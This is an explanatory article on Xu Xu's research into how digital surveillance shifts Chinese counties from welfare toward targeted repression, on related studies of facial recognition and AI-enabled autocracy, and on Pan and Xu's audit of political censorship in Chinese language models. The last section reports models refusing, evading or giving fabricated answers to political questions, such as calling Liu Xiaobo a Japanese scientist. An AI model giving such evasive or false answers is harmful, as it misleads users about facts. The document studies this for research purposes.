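# Xu Xu's research on surveillance and censorship, and its bearing on authoritarian AI and AI governance

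## How digital surveillance changes repression and welfare

Xu Xu is a political scientist at Princeton University, with a post in the Department of Politics and the School of Public and International Affairs. He studies how authoritarian governments, above all China's, gather information about citizens and limit what those citizens can find out. Xu took his doctorate at Pennsylvania State University in 2019 and was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford from 2020 to 2021. His work on digital surveillance examines what happens to arrests, public spending and public attitudes when police can follow people through databases, internet traffic and cameras. A newer line of work, with Jennifer Pan of Stanford, concerns censorship in language models, and its main publication, Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, came out in 2026. (Yiqing Xu of Stanford,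 who has written with both of them, is a different person.)

Xu's surveillance research is about police databases, ID scanners and street cameras. Its main work is *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2021. The years this research covers came before useful language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to whatever a user types. They also came before useful open-weight models, which are language models whose developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that fix a model's behaviour, so that others can run and modify the model.

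### The dictator's information problem

Dictatorships use repression (force or the threat of it) and co-optation (benefits in exchange for support) to control the people they exclude from power. A government can apply either one broadly or narrowly. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu argues that broad repression and narrow co-optation are poorly suited to everyday use. Indiscriminate repression invites sanctions, damages the economy, provokes backlash and can split the elite. Paying off selected opponents is difficult because committed opponents are expensive to buy, people who get nothing resent the payments, and neither side can trust the other to keep the bargain once the threat has passed.

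Stable dictatorships therefore lean on the remaining pair. Targeted repression means detaining, harassing or monitoring particular people whom a government takes to be opponents. Nonexclusive co-optation means winning public acquiescence with benefits open to everyone, such as welfare and public goods. (Xu limits the argument to stable regimes that can't simply live off oil or similar rents.)

A government's choice between repression and welfare depends on what it knows. Xu divides discontented citizens into radicals, who are strongly hostile to the regime and tend to organise protests, and moderates, who are more numerous and might join in. A protest that threatens the government needs both. The most efficient way to prevent one would be to remove the radicals early, but people who fear punishment hide their opinions, so the police can't tell a radical from a moderate or a loyal citizen.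 Xu calls this dictator's information problem "vertical" to distinguish it from the "horizontal" problem that most earlier research dealt with, in which dissidents don't know how many of their neighbours agree with them and so can't judge whether anyone would join a protest.

A government that can't identify radicals can still buy off moderates with public services. It doesn't need to know who the moderates are, because a clinic or pension scheme reaches everyone. This leaves the radicals hostile but without followers. Digital surveillance helps the police identify the radicals. Once they are likely enough to be found, arresting them costs less than keeping everyone content, and the government has less reason to fund these services.

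An example with invented numbers, which are not Xu's, shows when arrests become cheaper than welfare. A town of 1,000 people has 50 radicals. A universal benefit that keeps the moderates at home costs 1,000, and each arrest costs 10. If a share *p* of the people arrested are radicals, catching all 50 takes 50/*p* arrests and costs 500/*p*. Police who know nothing arrest at random, so *p* is 0.05 and they have to arrest the whole town, at a cost of 10,000. At *p* = 0.25, arrests cost 2,000, still twice as much as the benefit. The costs are equal at *p* = 0.5, and above that arrests are cheaper, costing 625 at *p* = 0.8. The town's grievances are the same throughout, but once the police identify radicals accurately enough, the government saves money by switching to arrests, and 950 people who would not have organised anything lose their benefit.

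The example omits the anger that wrongful arrests cause, which would raise the threshold above 0.5. It also omits the price of the surveillance system, though this matters less for a Chinese county because the central government paid for most of it.

Xu cites earlier work by Seva Gunitsky and Michael Miller suggesting that rulers who learn what citizens want may respond with policy concessions. On that view, surveillance should increase welfare spending in places where unrest threatens, whereas Xu's theory predicts a decrease. This makes the theory's prediction about welfare more informative than its prediction about arrests, which many people would have guessed.

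A second difficulty is that the information may not last. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) addresses Ronald Wintrobe's idea that repression leaves an autocrat less secure because it reduces information about discontent. If surveillance leads to arrests, and arrests teach people to keep quiet, *p* could gradually fall again. Xu accepts that this may happen in the long run, but argues that governments have a reason to keep repression low in intensity and out of sight, publicising a few cases to deter others and hiding the rest. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test by counting arrests, because if he is right, governments have a motive to conceal them.

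### County budgets and the first phase of the Golden Shield

Xu's evidence comes from the Golden Shield Project, China's police surveillance programme. The Ministry of Public Security proposed it in 1998, the central government began funding it in 2001, and the ministry completed the first phase in 2005. That phase gave local police a population database with each resident's photograph, ID number, address and household, linked to a separate list of people for high-priority monitoring. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports scanned IDs and reported where listed people went. A local official told Xu in an interview that when a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Other software searched websites and forums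 for keywords and matched the addresses of users' computers to the population records.

Counties are a good place to look for the trade-off because their governments pay for local police and most local welfare out of one limited budget, and their leaders' careers depend on keeping order. China has about 3,000 counties, counting city districts, with around 500,000 residents each on average.

Xu uses difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in counties that got the system with changes in counties that didn't. Comparing only their levels would mislead, since richer or more restless counties may have got the system first. If security spending rose by 30% in counties with the system and by 20% over the same years in the others, the estimated effect would be the extra 10 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if spending in the two groups would have grown at the same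 rate without the system. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether it grew at the same rate before the system was introduced.

For the first phase, Xu used county budgets from 1994 to 2007. He measured targeted repression by spending on local police, prosecutors and courts. This excludes the army, the paramilitary Armed Police and the cost of the Golden Shield itself, so a rise doesn't just reflect equipment purchases. After 2005, counties with the completed system spent 11.6% more on public security than expected from the comparison with other counties.

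That figure could be too high if counties already inclined to spend on repression also finished their systems sooner. Xu estimated a second model, which controls for the previous year's security spending instead of fixed differences between counties, and got 3.6%. The econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke have shown that the true effect lies between two such estimates, provided that one of the two models is right. A third method, which gives more weight to comparison counties whose earlier spending followed the same path as that of the surveillance counties, gives an increase of 6.9%. This is probably the best single estimate, because it deals most directly with the possibility that the counties' spending was already on different trends.

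The weak point is how Xu decided which counties had the system. In 2006 the ministry gave awards to about 40 prefectural police bureaus (one tier above the county) for excellent work on the first phase. Xu assumed that these prefectures had finished by 2005 and that the other 280 or so finished later. But the award-winning bureaus may have differed from the others in other ways, such as ambition or favour with the ministry, and could have been about to get more money anyway. The budget data also end in 2007, only two years after completion, and most of the gap appears in the second year.

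### Cameras and political prisoners

Spending measures what a government invests in repression, so Xu also studied detentions to measure repression itself. He examined the second phase of the Golden Shield, which added street cameras, using a database of political prisoners that the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China compiles from the lists of human rights organisations. He used 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017. About 82% involved political offences such as association, speech or spreading information, which are activities that help people coordinate a protest.

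The cameras arrived through a pilot scheme called the 3111 Initiative. Systems took effect in four cities in 2008, another 22 cities in 2010, and a last wave of about 470 counties and districts in 2012, for about 660 pilot counties in all. The ministry spread the pilots fairly evenly across the provinces as demonstrations for the rest of the country, and Xu found that past political arrests did not predict which counties it chose. This makes the scheme a better experiment than the first phase, where the "treated" counties had won prizes.

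Pilot counties with working cameras each had about 0.095 more recorded political prisoners a year, on average, than expected from the comparison. Xu describes this as almost a doubling, but it is a 73% increase over the average of 0.13 across all counties and years. The absolute numbers are small. Across 660 pilot counties, the estimate amounts to roughly 63 extra recorded prisoners a year, in a database that contains about 380 a year for the whole country. Controlling for the previous year's arrests lowers the estimate to 0.084. Without Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is unusually heavy, the estimate is 0.109, or 0.042 with that control. The result therefore doesn't depend on those regions, but the range of estimates makes its size less certain.

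Xu also considered whether the police were finding radicals or just using a broader definition of one, for instance by arresting people for what they looked at online. Most of the prisoners held for online activity had used the internet to mobilise others against the regime, and the result holds when he excludes all internet-related arrests, which make up about a tenth of the total.

Another doubt, which is harder to settle, concerns the staggered start dates, which Xu regards as a strength of the design. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (Callaway 2022) reviews later work on the limitations of the standard regression when places begin treatment at different times and the effect varies. The regression then partly compares counties that get cameras later with counties that already have them, so its estimate of the average effect is wrong if the effect in the early counties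 is still growing or fading. Xu's graph of the last wave, which is most of the sample, offers some reassurance. It compares those counties only with counties that never joined the scheme, and shows nearly identical trends before 2012 and a sharper rise in the pilot counties afterwards.

The largest group of cameras came into use in 2012, just as Xi Jinping rose to power late that year. In *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe increasing suppression of civil rights and intensifying mass surveillance across China from then on. If this crackdown affected all counties equally, it would cancel out of Xu's comparison, but if it was harsher in the kinds of counties that became pilots, Xu's estimate of the cameras' effect would include some of the crackdown's effect.

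Human rights groups' records also miss many detentions. *Disguised Repression*, by Pan, Xu and Xu, gives a reason to think governments cause some of these omissions deliberately. Authoritarian regimes charge opponents with nonpolitical crimes, which makes the public think less of them and less willing to act on their behalf. Lists of political prisoners probably undercount such cases. The undercount would bias a difference-in-differences estimate only if it changed over time within counties, and the bias could run in either direction. Police with better information might disguise more of their arrests, which would hide part of the effect of surveillance, while activists might watch cities with cameras more closely, which would exaggerate it.

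By 2017 the gap had closed, and pilot and non-pilot counties had about the same average number of prisoners. Xu suggests that local governments may already have arrested most dissidents, or that citizens may have learned to avoid detection, but says the data can't distinguish the two. The first explanation would mean that surveillance had worked, while the second would mean that the information problem was returning, much as one would expect from Wintrobe's dilemma. Cameras also spread well beyond the pilot counties over these years, which could have closed the gap even if they worked as well as before.

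### The evidence on welfare

If the theory is right, benefits should also fall. Xu tested this with the same two phases, measuring county spending in the first and physical quantities, such as hospital beds and harvests, in the second.

| Outcome | Phase | Estimated effect | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare spending | Databases | −30.7 million yuan a year | Yes |
| Agriculture spending | Databases | −9.9 million yuan a year | Yes |
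| Education spending | Databases | −4.3 million yuan a year | No |
| Hospital beds | Cameras | −2.4% | Yes |
| Grain output | Cameras | −4.7% | Yes |
| Oil crop output | Cameras | −10.8% | Yes |
| Cotton output | Cameras | −12.1% | Weakly |
| Welfare centres | Cameras | +0.6% | No |
| Beds in welfare centres | Cameras | −0.4% | No |
| Primary school pupils | Cameras | +0.6% | No |
| Middle school pupils | Cameras | +0.1% | No |

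Xu is explicit that welfare and public goods grew in both groups of counties, but more slowly where surveillance was in place. The negative numbers therefore reflect slower growth, not cuts. The decrease in public goods provision reported in the article's abstract is relative to what the comparison counties would predict.

The spending results fit the theory fairly well. If counties had used surveillance mainly to find out where people needed help, one would expect the opposite. The results might also arise simply because a county that spends more on police has less left for everything else. Xu replies that security spending rose by only 28.8 million yuan a year relative to other counties, while the three co-optation budgets together fell by about 45 million, some 60% more. The theory implies such a gap. In the invented town at *p* = 0.8, the government saves 1,000 on the benefit and spends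 only 625 on arrests.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because the 60% figure includes the shortfall in education, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without education, the excess is about 41%, or 12 million yuan, and the standard error on the welfare estimate alone is nearly that large. A budget squeeze therefore remains possible. Residents would be just as badly off, but the cause would be the cost of policing rather than a decision that their goodwill no longer mattered.

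The evidence from the camera phase is weaker. The cameras had no measurable effect on school enrolment or on the measures closest to what most people mean by welfare, which are the number of welfare centres and the beds in them. They had a modest effect on hospital beds. The large effects are on crop output, which Xu uses as a stand-in for county spending on agriculture, but harvests also depend on weather and on how much farmland a growing city has built over. Xu argues that city cameras could hardly have made rural spending more efficient, so efficiency can't explain the fall in output. But the distance between city cameras and rural fields also makes it harder to believe that the cameras caused the fall. The yearbooks behind these figures also contain no data on city districts, which make up more than a third of all county-level units and are the sort of place where the government was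 installing cameras.

Later writers tend to repeat both parts of the finding together. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a framework for studying digital dictatorship, summarizes it as more targeted repression, which reduces what the dictator spends on co-optation. Two independent measures support the increase in targeted repression, but the evidence for lower co-optation spending is mainly two years of budget data from counties in award-winning prefectures.

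### How far the result reaches to AI

Very little of the technology in these tests would be called AI today. The first phase used linked databases, ID scanners and keyword searches. Xu describes facial recognition and large-scale data analysis as recent additions to the camera network, and his data do not separate the cameras that had them from those that didn't. Applying the findings to surveillance AI, meaning AI that identifies or tracks people, therefore assumes that the same mechanism applies.

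The mechanism also applies outside China, because it depends on what a government knows about individuals and not on how it found out. Xu's example from outside China used a list of names rather than cameras. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed them through the bureaucracy in a simple computer program called Maisanta. Later research found that the earnings of people it identified as opponents fell by 5%.

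In the invented town, AI matters to the extent that it raises *p*. A camera that recognises faces in a crowd could do that, and so could software that reads every message in a city. But the returns shrink quickly. Raising *p* from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the cost of catching the 50 radicals from 10,000 to 1,000, while raising it from 0.5 to a perfect 1.0 saves only another 500. So the difference AI makes to a police force depends heavily on how well its older databases already worked, which Xu's estimates don't measure.

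## Whether AI surveillance strengthens autocracies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in a 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that AI could make dictatorships extremely hard to reform or overthrow. Autocrats today depend on people to carry out their orders, some of whom refuse when the orders become too cruel. An autocrat who could give the work to AI would escape that limit. Others expect AI to weaken dictatorships, because chatbots give citizens information and are difficult to censor. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Rory Truex asked two specialists on Chinese censorship about this disagreement: Margaret Roberts of the University of California, San Diego, and Xu's co-author Jennifer Pan. Both think the answer depends on how governments and citizens use the technology.

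Most of the measurements that bear on the dispute concern facial recognition, which Chinese police have been buying for long enough to study.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition helps Chinese police suppress unrest and whether police purchases help the AI industry. The study matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and facial recognition companies in the same prefectures. The data on unrest came from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news articles.

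Police bought more AI surveillance technology after unrest. When a prefecture had about 18 more unrest events in a quarter (one standard deviation), police purchases in the next quarter were higher by roughly 0.7 of a contract (about 0.20 standard deviations). That is a large difference in unrest, since the average prefecture had 2.4 events in a quarter. The average for purchases was 1.7 contracts. Purchases barely rose before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

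Something else, such as a local economic slump, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists looked for unrest that arose partly by chance, from the weather. Weather alone hardly predicted local unrest, but it helped on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The economists used a statistical procedure to select the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest. Using only the unrest predicted this way, they estimated an effect of 0.35 to 0.38. That is probably too high, because the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different splits was 0.24, much closer to the simple comparison.

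It is harder to tell whether the technology reduces unrest, because police buy more of it where unrest is common. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that favours unrest leads to less unrest where the police already own more facial recognition. In a prefecture with an average stock, a one standard deviation increase in such weather went with a 0.92 standard deviation increase in unrest. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter less. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no measurable difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect competent local governments that like new technology. The estimate is imprecise, though, and only two of its four versions are statistically significant at the 5% level.

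Cameras and facial recognition together reduced the effect of weather on unrest by more than half, while cameras alone had no detectable effect. But the same regression shows that prefectures with larger combined stocks of the two had more unrest when the weather was average, possibly because places with more unrest bought more. The study therefore shows that unrest became less sensitive to the weather, but it doesn't show that total unrest fell.

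The evidence on police jobs comes closest to testing Amodei's argument. Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The software therefore seems to have replaced some human enforcers but created work for others. Some of what enforcers do is hard to replace with a camera. Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes*, a study of surveillance in China, links both human agents and digital surveillance to fewer protests, but only having more human agents made complaints less likely to escalate into unrest. These agents know the residents and can choose whether to reassure or threaten them. A language model might be able to do some of this, but neither study covers language models.

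### Police contracts and the AI industry

In the second half of *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues followed firms whose first government contract came from police in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than expected, a rise of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. A police contract brings in money and can also give a company access to government data, such as street video, that it can reuse to train other products.

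Any government contract might help a young company, so the economists also compared these firms with firms whose first contract was in a similarly restless place but with a public body other than the police. Police contracts led to between 4 and 10 more products, depending on the statistical controls. Firms with police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, a big difference in an industry where few firms export.

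The two halves together describe a feedback loop in which unrest leads police to buy AI, the purchases improve the technology, and the better technology helps control unrest. The economists don't claim that AI is yet the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation.

### Identification or deterrence

The *AI-tocracy* results fit Xu's, but they don't test the same mechanism. Xu links the arrest of identified radicals to lower welfare spending, but *AI-tocracy* contains no data on arrests or welfare spending. Facial recognition may have reduced unrest because police detained the organisers, or because people who knew about the cameras stayed at home. If people stayed at home, the police learned nothing new about who the radicals were. The government might still cut welfare because the streets were quiet, but not for the reason Xu gives.

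Another of Xu's studies supports the deterrence explanation. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu 2023) reports an experiment with 539 students at two Chinese universities. They read that a university had moved students into worse dormitories without a refund and that students planned to petition the Ministry of Education. Some then read that the university was using student informers, some that it was monitoring students digitally, and some that it didn't know who was taking part in the petition.

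On average, the students expected about 44% of their dormitory to join the protest. Digital surveillance lowered this estimate by 16 percentage points, and informers lowered it by 18. Digital surveillance also reduced students' own willingness to take part by 0.28 points on a four-point scale. Further analysis suggested that this was mainly because they expected fewer others to join. Surveillance can therefore worsen the "horizontal" information problem among citizens even if the police identify no radicals.

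Informers lowered students' trust in one another by 1.4 points on a scale of 0 to 10, compared with 0.6 for digital surveillance. They also lowered approval of the university by 1.4 points, while digital surveillance had no statistically significant effect on approval. Xu concludes that digital surveillance can expand quickly because it offends people less. The experiment probably overstates the contrast, because the informer scenario also described betrayal and people trading secrets for personal gain.

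Xu checked the findings on digital surveillance against a national survey that was under way in August 2015, when explosions in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people and online surveillance and censorship increased sharply. People interviewed just after the explosions were less confident about speaking freely and petitioning the government than people interviewed just before, but they trusted one another as much. The disaster itself could have shaken their confidence, but people felt less secure in provinces with more pilot counties for the Golden Shield, as one would expect if surveillance was responsible.

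Deterrence may also wear off. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan 2025) used two Chinese pilot projects that coincided with national surveys. It found that surveillance made people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakened as they got used to being watched and reassessed the risk of breaking the rules.

### Surveillance AI abroad

If facial recognition helps the Chinese government, other autocrats may want it too. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected data on 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature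 democracy. American exports did not show this difference.

The timing of these governments' purchases suggests that unrest may prompt them. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy was about 7 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, or 9 to 10 points with further controls. The economists found no rise in the two years before or after, and no similar pattern among mature democracies or for American surveillance AI.

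The measure of unrest is much broader than the one in *AI-tocracy*. It includes events that GDELT classes as coercion or investigations, so a government crackdown could itself count as unrest. A government that was already becoming more repressive might then appear to buy cameras in response to unrest, when the crackdown and the purchases were parts of the same policy.

It is even less certain whether the purchases keep autocrats in power. Elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest, but Beraja and colleagues say that a government's decision to tighten control may have led to both the imports and the decline. They also found a similar association for American surveillance AI, though the estimate was less precise. Of the 21 countries that imported more than the median amount in such periods,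 one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With so few cases, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

### Errors, evasion and missing data

In the interview, Truex raises the problem of false positives, citing Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian's article "The Limits of Authoritarian AI". He imagines a system that wrongly flags 5 to 10 of every 100 people. Surveillance that wrongly identifies people as dissidents creates grievances. If the police make the system less sensitive, it misses more real dissidents, so no setting avoids both errors.

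These error rates make a large difference in the invented town from the previous section, which has 50 radicals among 1,000 people. Suppose the system finds every radical and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The police arrest about 98 people at a cost of 980, slightly less than the 1,000 that the universal benefit costs. If the system wrongly flags 10%, they arrest 145 people at a cost of 1,450, and the benefit is cheaper. Even at the lower error rate, nearly half of those arrested are innocent, and the calculation leaves out their anger and that of their families.

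That anger may not restrain the government much, though. Pan says in the interview that Chinese officials have reason to tolerate many false positives to avoid missing a real threat. Pan attributes the 2022 protests against the zero-COVID lockdowns to the lockdowns' disruption of daily life for a large share of the population. Surveillance that harms only a small minority might provoke no such backlash. Roberts adds that more accurate AI could strengthen surveillance by reducing wrongful accusations. So the objection from false positives should weaken as the technology improves.

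Roberts also expects citizens to adapt. Dissidents learn how the government tracks them and change their behaviour, and the government responds with more surveillance. AI might also do some of the work of civil society organisations the Chinese government has suppressed, for example by searching thousands of official documents for evidence against a local government. Pan doubts that anyone can yet predict the net effect. AI helps a government sort information, but it also produces far more of it. These are informed judgements rather than measurements, and Roberts still considers AI surveillance a serious concern.

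Eddie Yang of Purdue University makes a more specific objection, which Roberts describes. Software learns to recognise sensitive posts from examples, but censors delete such posts and frightened people don't write them, so it has few examples to learn from. This matters little in quiet times, but in a crisis people suddenly write things unlike anything in the training data, and the software fails when the government most needs it.

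Yang applies the dictator's information problem to AI. This argument answers Xu's theory only in part, because much of the surveillance that Xu studied follows people whom the police have already listed. A camera that matches a known petitioner's face to an ID photograph doesn't need examples of dissent. The shortage of data matters when the police want software to pick out radicals who aren't on any list, and Xu's theory depends on finding those people too. Even then, the police can use records of travel and contacts, which are harder to falsify than opinions, and a government could train its models on uncensored text from abroad. Yang's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will give autocrats reliable warning of a sudden crisis, but a weaker reason to expect that known dissidents will escape surveillance.

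### Whether people resist

Chinese citizens' views of surveillance depend heavily on its form. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran the same experiment on two online samples, with 2,133 respondents in total. Everyone read that surveillance helps fight crime and control epidemics. Some also read that the state uses it to monitor the whole population, some that it is used against dissent, and some both. One example was the use of COVID health codes to stop people from withdrawing money from their bank accounts. Respondents then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

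| Type of surveillance | Average support | Fall in support after reading about both uses |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential areas | about 3.30 | 5.4% |
| Smartphone location tracking | about 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Monitoring of smartphone use | about 2.2 | 12.6% |

Support for cameras stayed high even among people who had just read about repression. This matters for *AI-tocracy* because cameras supply the images for police facial recognition. Monitoring of smartphone use was unpopular from the start. But the "resistance" in the study's title consists of answers to a questionnaire, mostly from internet users under 40. Disapproval also doesn't seem to stop the police. Officers told Chen and Zhan in interviews that location tracking had become their preferred surveillance tool.

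Xu reached a similar conclusion with Genia Kostka and Xun Cao about China's social credit system, a set of government schemes that reward and punish people and companies for their conduct. Students supported the system less once they learned that the government could use it for repression. Public support for surveillance in China therefore depends partly on people not knowing about its repressive use, which gives the government another reason to hide repression.

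Charging critics with nonpolitical crimes can reduce public sympathy for them. Part of the evidence is a survey experiment that Pan and colleagues ran in 2022 with 1,065 people in China. Respondents had less sympathy for a hypothetical dissident, and were more willing to support the punishment, when the charge was nonpolitical instead of political. The researchers also studied millions of posts on the social media platform Weibo from before and after a 2013 crackdown on online critics. Critics with larger followings were more likely to face nonpolitical charges, and those who did received less public sympathy. The Weibo evidence is weaker than the experiment because the government chose which critics faced which charges.

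Pan and colleagues argue that governments are better off basing such charges on real offences, since the public may be able to disprove invented ones. Surveillance very plausibly helps governments find real offences, though the study doesn't test this. Software that searches a critic's payments, messages and movements for dissent could search the same records for tax evasion or visits to prostitutes, and the resulting arrest wouldn't look political.

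## What Pan and Xu found in Chinese language models

In China, private companies carry out much of the online censorship that the state requires. Social media platforms have to find and delete forbidden posts, and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can fine or shut down companies that fail to. Since 2023, companies have had to censor their language models too. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu tested how models from Chinese companies answer political questions.

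### The rules and their enforcement

The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, whether through a chatbot or an API, an interface that lets other software query the model. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability, as well as terrorist content, obscenity and false information.

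Article 9 makes the company responsible for what its model writes. Under Article 14, a company that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for example by training it further) and report the matter to the authorities. It must also keep records of users who do something illegal with the service, and report them.

Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the CAC. According to Pan and Xu, 238 generative AI services completed the filing in 2024. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public, so a company that only published a model's parameters for use abroad would seem to fall outside the rules. Pan and Xu describe the rules more broadly, as requiring government approval of every Chinese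 model before release.

Specialised CAC teams also audited models, mainly for how often they answered politically sensitive questions appropriately, according to a Carnegie Endowment report that Pan and Xu cite. Companies can prepare for this kind of test. An early set of safety requirements, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has sections on a keyword library and a bank of test questions that a model should refuse.

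From April to July 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". The CAC reported that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted stricter standards for collecting web pages, which affects what its models learn. It also reported that 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved the software that recognises politically sensitive and pornographic content and blocks it before it reaches users. The CAC has an incentive to advertise its successes, but its account is still the most direct evidence that companies changed their systems under official pressure.

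China has added rules since then without replacing the Interim Measures. A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has set basic safety requirements for generative AI services since November 2025. In its translation with commentary, also titled *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts in an industry with such fierce competition and frequent releases. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law raised penalties from 1 January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 21 of the Interim Measures relies on this law, among others, for its punishments. Rules on AI companions followed in July 2026, but they don't apply to question-answering services or work assistants, as the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 reported in *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). China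 Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes tougher enforcement this year, mostly over the labelling of AI-generated content and rules for particular sectors.

### The 145 questions

In June 2023, Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, nearly all in the form "Please tell me about" a person, event, organisation or law. They took the topics from events that the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it banned the whole site in 2015. They asked four China-origin models and five American ones every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, but couldn't obtain that many from Ernie Bot.

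Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was empty, or if it was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". This method agreed with human and AI judgements more than 90% of the time. They also measured the length of each reply and whether it was "completely inaccurate", meaning it left out the key parts of the right answer. For Gao Yu, for instance, the key parts were that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The accuracy scores agreed with human judgements 83% of the time, so the errors could be as large as many of the differences between models.

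The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. Ranges show the effect of different settings for how randomly a model chooses its words.

| Model | Origin | Tested | Refusals | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36% | 21–23% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2 "uncensored" | US | 2023 | 2.8% | not scored |
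| GPT-4 | US | 2023 | 1.6–2.4% | 10–11% |
| Llama 2 | US | 2023 | 1.3% | not scored |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 2023 | 0% | 6–7% |
| GPT-4o | US | 2025 | under 0.1% | 8% |

Chinese and American models differ widely in how often they refuse to answer, with no overlap between the two groups. BaiChuan refused questions about democracy movements most often, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies. The other Chinese models had a similar pattern.

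The gap in accuracy is much less consistent. Only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot were clearly less accurate than the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM had slightly lower rates of complete inaccuracy than GPT-4, and neither differs significantly from GPT-3.5 in the supplement to Pan and Xu's article. BaiChuan's low rate of 8% may make it look more accurate than it is, because a model that refuses most of the hard questions has fewer chances to get them wrong. If the 8% is a share of all its replies, including refusals, BaiChuan was completely wrong on about 21% of the questions it answered.

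Length is the weakest of the three measures because GPT-4o accounts for most of the difference. Excluding refusals, the Chinese models' replies averaged roughly 360 characters and the American models' about 505. But GPT-4o's replies run to nearly 1,000 characters, and without them the American average is about 385.

Pan and Xu found three patterns in the inaccurate answers:

- Refutation disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, and added that China is a country ruled by law.
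- Avoidance leaves out the main point. Asked about internet censorship, a model wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.
- Fabrication replaces the facts with invented ones. A model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

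The last of these may not be deliberate. Language models often invent details about subjects that are rare in their training data, and Pan and Xu accept that some of the inaccurate answers could have arisen this way. An invented biography would also be an odd way for a company to comply with the rules, since it breaks Article 4's ban on false information. Censorship may still be the underlying cause if it removed information about Liu Xiaobo from the Chinese internet before the model was trained.

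### Did the rules cause the gap?

One reason Chinese models could differ from American ones that has little to do with the Interim Measures is their training data. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) use the term "censorship bias" for the bias a model learns from censored text. Pan and Xu reasoned that if this explained the gap, a model should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

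This is evidence against training data being the whole explanation, but the comparison is imperfect because some of the questions aren't literal translations. The English questions use the term "Great Chinese Famine", while the Chinese ones use the official name, the "three years of difficulty". Similarly, the "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for people paid to post pro-government comments, becomes "internet commentators" in Chinese. If the blunter English wording provoked more refusals, the true effect of language is larger than it appears in the study.

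Chinese and American models might also differ because Chinese companies have less money and computing power, or customers who want different things. To test this, Pan and Xu compared the models on 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and the Charity Law. A generally weak or overcautious model would do badly on these too. The Chinese models refused these questions far less often than they did the full set of 145, and the gap with American models was much smaller.

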